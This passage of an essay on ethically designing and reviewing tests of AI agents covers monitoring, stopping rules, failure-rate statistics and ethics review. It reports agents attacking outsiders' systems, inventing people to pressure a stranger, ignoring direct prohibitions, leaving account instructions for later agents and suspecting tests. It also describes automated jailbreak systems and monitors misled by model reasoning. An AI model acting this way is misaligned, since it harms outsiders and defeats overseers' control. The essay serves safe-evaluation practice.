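False alarms also make the agent look weaker than it is, because they are most likely to end the longest runs early. If a run has 5,000 actions and the monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000, it will cut short about 39% of the runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. In a hacking test, the evaluator has asked the agent to probe the practice network aggressively, so the monitor has to distinguish that network from everything around it.

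Some monitors read the model's written reasoning, which can mislead them. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model had concluded in its reasoning that the attack was fine. Checking network traffic avoids this problem, since a connection to a stranger's server is out of bounds whatever the agent believes. Reading the reasoning is still useful for catching an agent that is planning an attack but hasn't started.

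### When to stop, and how many runs

Contracts for ordinary security tests set conditions for stopping and require testers to tell the client if they come across live business data. Evaluators of AI agents can build similar conditions into the software, so that a run ends when the agent contacts an unlisted address or opens what look like real customer records. Stopping then reduces realism only slightly, because the agent has already gone outside the test.

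The evaluator also needs a rule for stopping the whole test. If 21% of runs go wrong, an evaluator who does them one at a time and stops at the first bad one will do about five runs on average. Only one of those will be bad, compared with the nine bad runs AISI had with Mythos 5. If the evaluator starts 20 runs at once, about four will go wrong before the rule can help. A sensible compromise is to start with a small batch and read the records before running more. The rule depends on live monitoring, because it does nothing if bad runs go unnoticed for three days.

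Stopping at the first bad run makes the measurement less precise, but a developer that has seen its agent attack a stranger has enough reason to fix something. Evaluators can also stop once they have learned enough. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable.

Evaluators also choose how long each run lasts. AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear, so a few long runs may reveal more than many short ones. But a long run gives the agent more time to act outside the test's scope.

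### What a clean record can show

Evaluators often judge the risk of the next run by the results of earlier ones. In AISI's July test, agents took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely by model. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 36%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 1 of 35 (3%, with an interval from 0.1% to 15%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

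The clean record of those five models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went wrong in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without a problem.

A longer record of clean runs is stronger evidence, but it can't rule out a low failure rate. If each run has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 runs, this falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the 95% upper limit on p after 100 clean runs is about 3%. (Dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.) At that rate, another 122 runs would produce three or four bad ones on average. The true rate may be much lower, but 100 clean runs aren't enough to establish that.

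In the earlier example with four designs, the evaluator excluded any test with more than a 0.5% chance of seriously harming outsiders. If every bad run did serious harm, a test of 122 runs would meet that limit only if fewer than about 0.004% of runs went wrong. Establishing a rate that low would take roughly 73,000 clean runs.

Most bad runs probably don't do serious harm, and AISI found no real-world harm from its ten bad runs. But if even one bad run in 100 did serious harm, a 43-run test of Mythos 5 would have about a 9% chance of seriously harming someone, which is 17 times the limit. An evaluator therefore can't justify open internet access with a good record alone, and needs barriers that work even when the agent misbehaves.

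These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but AISI's were not. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes an agent that left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. Because one bad run can lead to others in this way, Mythos 5's 21% may overstate the rate for agents that start with nothing left over from earlier runs.

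Dependence also makes a clean record less reassuring, because problems cluster and the evaluator may not have encountered a cluster yet. Suppose 100 clean runs came in ten batches of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between runs in the same batch. The standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The 100 runs are then equivalent to about 36 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3% to 8%. Using a fresh machine for each run would help, but it wouldn't remove an account that an agent had left on a public website.

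Changing the model is a bigger problem. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. GPT-5.5 never did so in 500 runs, which puts an upper limit of 0.6% on its rate. The later GPT-5.6 Sol did it in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Among Anthropic's models, the rate was 8% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for Mythos 5, then 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. An evaluator who relied on an older model's record could easily be wrong about a newer model's rate by a factor of ten.

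GPT-5.5's reasoning also made its perfect score less reassuring. When the model didn't go through with an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not the harm or the rules. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might get past those obstacles.

The low rates for the newest Anthropic models are also uncertain, because those models were more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The simulated rates are therefore more useful for deciding which models need the strictest containment than for estimating how often the models would attack real people.

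### How practice changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI could resume most of its testing. By then AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. Anthropic had announced on 31 August that outside cyber testing of its models had resumed, after a pause of several weeks for unreleased models.

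Governments then issued more general advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 16 October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November) covers tests in which agents can run code or use networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. It advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Mythos 5 ignored a direct prohibition in 12% of runs, which supports that advice.

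OpenAI described its own changes six days later in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems so that it can find the gaps first.

| Source | Access | Monitoring and stopping | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A justification each time for internet access | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions | What counts as a good justification |
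| CNA, on Anthropic | Unexpected internet access triggers a block | Task ends and a person gets an alert | What counts as aggressive probing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | A strict allowlist "where possible", through a monitored gateway | Ways to block or end agent activity rapidly | When an allowlist isn't possible |
| *Securing AI testing environments* | Limited permissions and short-lived passwords or keys | Emergency shutdown that operators have tested | Which kinds of misuse to plan for |
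| OpenAI | No live internet while training its leading models | Monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools | Whether the combined protections are enough |

The biggest judgement is how much risk to accept, and the US agencies leave it to the organisation running the test. According to the National Law Review's summary of the practices, an organisation should assess the risks and start only when its leadership is satisfied. That is a weak standard if the leadership badly wants the results. AISI's rule has the advantage that somebody must give a reason for internet access, which a colleague can then question.

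Under the US practices, one risk assessment can cover many runs. This is reasonable for repeated runs of the same model, but the assessment should expire when the model changes, as AISI's should have.

The US agencies also ask organisations to set criteria for near misses, events that could foreseeably have led to an incident but didn't. Near misses should be more common than incidents, so an evaluator can use them to recognise when a clean record is partly luck. In May, for example, OpenAI's agents were already using its software service in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. That was arguably a near miss, and treating it as one might have prevented the July break-in.

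None of this is compulsory. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, but hopes good practice will later inform formal standards. The National Law Review article predicts that the US practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. If so, an outsider suing for negligence could cite the missing allowlist as evidence.

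### Whether tighter tests miss too much

Criminals aren't limited to an allowlist, so a restricted test may miss dangers that they would find. The July incident is probably the best evidence for this objection. AISI had not expected its agents to invent people and use them to pressure a stranger, and a sealed network with no strangers in it would not have revealed this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues later reproduced it in simulation, but they already knew what to look for.

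Restrictions can also make agents look less skilled than they are. Barnett and Thiergart show with GPT-4 Turbo that better tools can turn a poor score into a high one. An agent without internet access may lack the tools it needs. Simulations can also give misleading results, because an agent that detects the simulation may behave differently.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, which draws on an article by Ava Callegari, describes widening an agent's access in stages to keep most of the realism. The agent starts with simulated networks and copies of real services, then moves to closely monitored environments with authorised targets and decoy data. Evaluators would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

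The order of the stages matters because many tests can end early. If an agent breaks into everything on a simulated network, the developer already knows that it needs restricting, and testing it with wider access would add little. Only agents that do badly in the early stages need further testing, and they are usually less capable. A weak agent can still be reckless, so the evaluator should also check in simulation how often it attacks outsiders. Based on the simulated results, testing of Mythos 5 would end at the first stage.

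Some evidence suggests that limited access is workable. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other tests, and it has resumed most of its work under the new rules. This shows that evaluators can run restricted tests, but not that the results are as informative as those from less restricted tests. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison in which the same agents attempt the same tasks with different levels of access.

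To measure how much downloads matter, an evaluator could give half the agents a sealed network and the other half the same network with downloads. This comparison would be fairly easy and need not endanger anyone. With about 170 independent runs in each group, the evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 65%. A large rise would mean that sealed tests underestimate the danger, while no difference would leave evaluators little reason to allow downloads.

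A test in which an agent can only download files wouldn't show whether it can trick strangers into running malicious code, because it can't contact anyone. To test that, an evaluator could recruit people who agree to receive deceptive messages at some point over the next few months, and give them computers with nothing valuable on them.

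## Writing the justification and having it checked

Before a test starts, the evaluator should explain in writing why they chose its design. Colleagues, regulators and anyone the test later harms can then dispute the stated reasons, and the evaluator can't invent better ones afterwards.

### What to write down

A good justification begins with the question the test is meant to answer and the decision that depends on the answer. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French AI evaluation institute tells evaluators to establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If no result would change the next step, the test can't justify putting anyone at risk.

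The evaluator then lists the alternatives, including a safer version of the test and no test at all, and gives the reason for rejecting each. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises AI developers to record why they made a decision, why they rejected other options, and what the trade-offs were. The list of alternatives is probably the most useful part of the justification, because a risky test can look reasonable until the reader learns that a much safer one would have been enough.

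In the justification, the evaluator also has to name the people who could be hurt and state whether those people have agreed to the risk. The evaluator sets limits in advance, such as the number of runs and the events that would end the test, and states what would prompt a reconsideration. A written commitment to reassess internet access for each more capable model might have prevented AISI's July incident.

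USENIX, which runs a leading computer security conference, asks for most of this in its 2026 ethics guidelines. Authors must list everyone their work could affect, describe the harms they did and didn't manage to reduce, and explain why they did the research and why they want to publish it. If they experimented on live systems without consent, they should have considered other methods, including more difficult ones. USENIX does not accept ethics-board approval, or earlier researchers' use of the same procedure, as a substitute for this analysis. It also warns authors against choosing what they want to do and then looking for an ethical argument to support it.

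Reasons of permissibility explain why an evaluator may use a method at all, and reasons of preference explain why it is better than the other permitted methods. If an evaluator writes that testing on strangers' computers is "on balance the most realistic and affordable option", the reader can't tell whether the evaluator ever treated the strangers' lack of consent as a barrier or just let realism outweigh it. Stating the two kinds of reason separately makes this clear and makes the plan easier to check and update. A lawyer can assess the exclusions without knowing statistics, and the evaluator can switch to a cheaper simulator without reopening the question of consent.

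*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) similarly distinguishes a paper's limitations section, which covers what researchers can know from their results, from its ethics section, which covers what they ought to do. But some ethical reasons favor a choice without requiring it. An evaluator who picks the safer of two permissible tests should say that both were permissible. Otherwise they could present a choice made for convenience as ethically required.

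### What evaluators write now

*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which one AI model designs systems for attacking others. In each generation, it writes several attack systems and keeps the most successful. These systems got harmful answers from the small open model Llama-3-8B for 98% of the requests in a standard test set, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for all of them. Yuan and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the work could help researchers find risks before a model's release. They concede that malicious people could misuse it and that it might make sophisticated attacks easier to develop, but conclude that its contribution "substantially outweighs its risks".

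That may be true, but the statement contains no estimate of the benefits or risks and no comparison with another method. Yuan and colleagues do explain elsewhere that they preferred to automate the design work because it is expensive and prone to bias when people do it by hand. The search itself probably endangered nobody, because it attacked models on the researchers' own computers. The greater risk comes from their plan to publish the code and the best attack systems. They could instead share the systems only with vetted researchers, or warn the affected developers and publish some months later. They discuss neither option in the statement, so a reader can't tell why they preferred full release.

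*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) has a better statement. The experiments exposed a model to harsh criticism, which might harm it if it has interests. The researchers considered three ways to limit any harm, including dropping the unpleasant conditions and abandoning the experiment. They went ahead because they thought the knowledge could protect many future systems. In pilot tests, mild criticism had no distinguishable effect, and extreme language could make the model stop engaging. A reader may find the benefit speculative but can see why a gentler experiment would not have worked.

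Many statements list precautions without comparing methods. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that the researchers reviewed every task by hand, used no real user data and ran everything in isolated environments. These details are useful, but the paper also asserts that isolation "prevents any real-world impact", and after the escapes of 2026 a reader would want to know how the team had checked this. System cards can leave similar gaps. The GPT-5.6 card reports 700,000 hours of chip time, which indicates how hard OpenAI searched for jailbreaks but not whether a different search would have found more.

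Official guidance covers only part of the problem. In July 2026 a network of public bodies from nine countries and the EU published NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers automated tests such as multiple-choice questions. It tells evaluators to choose tests that measure what they claim to measure, and to design them with comparability, realism and cost in mind, but it does not include permissibility among its criteria. This is understandable, since a multiple-choice test seldom hurts anyone and the document excludes red-teaming, agent tests and uplift trials. It does require evaluators to justify switching safeguards on or off, but only in terms of the test's objective, which can explain why an evaluator wants the safeguards off but not why it is safe to remove them. UK AISI reports that the network will work on agents next, where permissibility matters much more.

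### How much readers learn from ethics statements

The largest trial of compulsory statements took place in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to discuss its effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed all 1,898 papers. The average statement had 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". On average, authors used words for positive effects 4.6 times and words for negative effects 3.6 times. NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later.

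Voluntary statements are often missing. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Many of those papers were theoretical and may have had little to discuss. But only 159 papers weighed risks against benefits or described reducing the risks. Even when authors did discuss ethics, the researchers could rarely identify the deeper reasoning.

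Researchers may also write about a danger without doing much to reduce it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts. In the other half, withholding them was the only concrete precaution the study found. Preprints discussed ethical issues about one and a half times as often as formally published papers, yet 68% of preprints released code or prompts, compared with 40% of published papers.

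Requiring ethics statements has mixed effects. USENIX required an ethics section in every paper for its 2025 conference and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers about such rules. More than half said that writing the section helped them reflect on their work, but two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having an AI write it. Authors who take the section seriously can therefore benefit from writing it, but readers can learn very little from it about whether they did.

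*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) contrasts a good and a bad ethics statement for the same study. The good one says that the choice of papers was biased and that researchers might treat the study's advice as boxes to tick. The bad one says that the authors obtained the papers legally, which is true but addresses a concern nobody would have had.

### A companion chatbot and users in crisis

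Suppose a company has built a companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend, and wants to know how the chatbot treats people who are thinking about suicide. The company has four ways to find out.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users in crisis, unsupervised | Shows what people do after an answer | Staff may not be able to step in | The users |
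| Trained actors | Can improvise over a long conversation | Slow and expensive | The actors |
| Simulated users, played by an AI | Thousands of conversations at low cost | May not write like people in distress | Staff who read the results |
| Past conversations, with consent | Real people's own words | Can't react to what the chatbot says | People whose records leak |

The company should exclude the unsupervised test on real users. The other three are permissible with precautions, so it can rank them by what it would learn from each.

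Records of past conversations leave out most of the worst cases, because people who have died can't consent to their use and people who are still unwell may not be able to. The records also stop being realistic after the tested chatbot's first reply, because the person's later messages were responding to different replies. They are most useful for checking whether simulated users open a conversation the way real people do.

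Actors are more flexible, but a company can't afford many of them. If the chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation in 1,000, then 200 conversations with actors have only an 18% chance of revealing it, while 5,000 simulated ones have a 99% chance. This assumes that simulated users provoke the mistake as often as real people would, which is why the company still needs the other two methods. Its justification could read as follows:

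> The company must decide whether to release the chatbot to adults. The team will test whether it recognises users at risk of suicide, directs them to help and avoids encouraging self-harm. The team has excluded an unsupervised test on people in crisis, however realistic, because a bad answer could kill someone before staff could step in. Skipping testing altogether would only move the risk to customers. The other three methods are permissible with the precautions below. The 5,000 simulated conversations come first because only they can reveal rare mistakes. Past conversations will show whether the simulated users are realistic, and 200 conversations with actors will test longer exchanges. Staff and actors may find the work distressing and can stop at any time on full pay. The team will delete the records afterwards because a leak could expose the people who wrote them. The chatbot fails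 if it encourages self-harm even once or misses more than 2% of users at risk. A pass justifies only a small trial supervised by clinicians. The team will repeat the test whenever the model changes, and will rethink its methods if clinicians find the simulated users unrealistic. A psychiatrist with no stake in the product approved this plan before testing began.

A critic can object to particular parts of this, such as the 2% limit. That may be far too many people to miss, although a stricter limit could produce a chatbot that sends people to a crisis line when they have only had a bad day. The plan also has to include the number of conversations, because "not even once" is easier to meet in 200 conversations than in 5,000.

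If the chatbot were already on the market, people in crisis would be using it, so the company would have to fix or restrict it while running the safer tests.

### Who checks it

University ethics boards review research on human subjects, so they never see the justification for much AI testing. *RedRFT* (2025), which presents a set of tools for comparing automated attacks on AI models, stated that its work involved no human subjects when a conference form asked about ethics-board approval. Yuan and colleagues mention a board's protocol only for the part of their study in which five people judged whether attacks had succeeded. The approval in *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how models represent dangerous knowledge, likewise covered the labelling of harmful requests by two workers. These people needed protection from disturbing material, but the larger risk in both studies was that someone would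 misuse the prompts, answers or attack systems.

Sending review boards more of this work would not be enough. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that boards have no authority over what others do with published findings. Sri Ramulu and colleagues add that boards may decline to review work on security flaws or lack the expertise to do it. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) reports that European research institutions often have no formal ethics review of research ideas, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found the same gap in companies and nonprofits. One nonprofit's policy manager responded by funding student fellowships at universities, which do have boards.

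Conferences review ethics after the research is over, too late to prevent harm. According to Hantke and colleagues, conference ethics committees question researchers about ethically doubtful papers and advise the chairs, who decide whether to publish. A rejected paper may appear elsewhere, and one interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Some junior researchers wanted advice while planning their studies, but several senior ones thought committees lacked the time. An earlier advice service had closed because few people used it. The researchers who most needed it had probably not noticed that their work raised ethical questions.

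Conference rules can discourage bad behaviour. USENIX explicitly treats it as unethical to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway and then publish advice on how others could avoid it. But a company that doesn't want to publish at a conference can ignore its rules.

That leaves internal sign-off as the main check on many company tests. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document, review and approve their experiments before they start setting up the model. The approval is worth more if it comes from someone who can refuse and who doesn't report to the head of the product. The company should also record that person's objections, so it can't later claim nobody saw the problem.

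Outside evaluators can check a developer's results, but they often get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The highest would let evaluators examine and retrain the model.

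Someone who only reviews a test design needs much less than that. They need the written plan, a description of the test environment and permission to inspect the machines, none of which requires access to the model's weights. This kind of review could happen before a test and would cost far less than METR's investigation at OpenAI, which came after the harm.

Contracts can help when a fault is discovered later. In the summer of 2026, Irregular's clients disclosed incidents that Irregular then traced to the same problem in one test scenario. A commentary in SC Media argues that a testing company should keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its internet access and the model's safeguards. The company should have to tell a client about a serious fault in any set-up the client's tests used, even if another client's test revealed it. The client should also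 be able to have its past runs checked against the faulty set-up.

These terms would be easy to write into a contract but hard to meet without good records, so clients should ask for them before testing begins. They protect the client but not the owner of a website that an agent attacked, so the contract should also require whichever company discovers the attack to tell the owner.

### Conflicts of interest

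The person who writes the justification usually wants to run the test. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) acknowledges this about its own proposed experiments, some of which would threaten a model or put it under sustained pressure. The paper recommends using no more pressure than the result requires. It notes that the investigators who would decide how much that is also have an interest in their hypothesis succeeding, and suggests that people outside the project review the plan.

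Money creates a similar problem, because a testing company that depends on a few developers for income has reason to approve the designs they like. Experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* doubted the neutrality of research by AI companies, though these companies have data and skilled researchers that others lack. USENIX asks authors to disclose funding and relevant interests, and bars reviewers who share an employer with an author, have recently worked with one or belong to an organisation that funds the research.

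Readers can be more careful if they know about a conflict of interest, but disclosing it doesn't make the judgement any more impartial. A developer can pay for a review without controlling it if somebody else picks the reviewer, the fee doesn't depend on the conclusion, and the reviewer is free to publish objections.

Reviewers have their own reasons to be biased toward refusal. If they approve a test that hurts someone, people will blame them, but hardly anyone will notice if they block a useful one. They should therefore have to explain refusals in writing too, and say what the evaluator could change to get approval.

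### Whether review takes too long

Reviewing tests takes time, and a dangerous model may do harm while evaluators wait for permission to study it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier findings that ethics review can be slow and expensive enough to delay research, though not every board has this problem. The researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed also warned that too many rules encourage people to do the minimum.

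The objection is weaker when the model hasn't been released, because the urgency then comes from the developer's own schedule, and the developer can postpone the release. Unreviewed tests can also cause long delays. After the July incident, it was about two months before AISI could report that it was able to resume most of its testing. But review could easily cause as much delay. Adding three days to each of 20 tests, run one after another, would also add two months.

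Only tests that could seriously hurt someone should need review. A multiple-choice test needs no approval beyond the evaluator's own, and neither does rerunning an approved test on the same model in the same environment. For riskier tests, the reviewer can read the plan while engineers build the environment, so the review adds little or no delay.

In a real emergency, such as when criminals are already using a released model in a new kind of attack, evaluators can begin with sealed tests under an existing approval. An on-call reviewer can respond within a day to requests for anything riskier. The exclusion rules should still apply, because an evaluator in a hurry is more likely to misjudge the danger to strangers.
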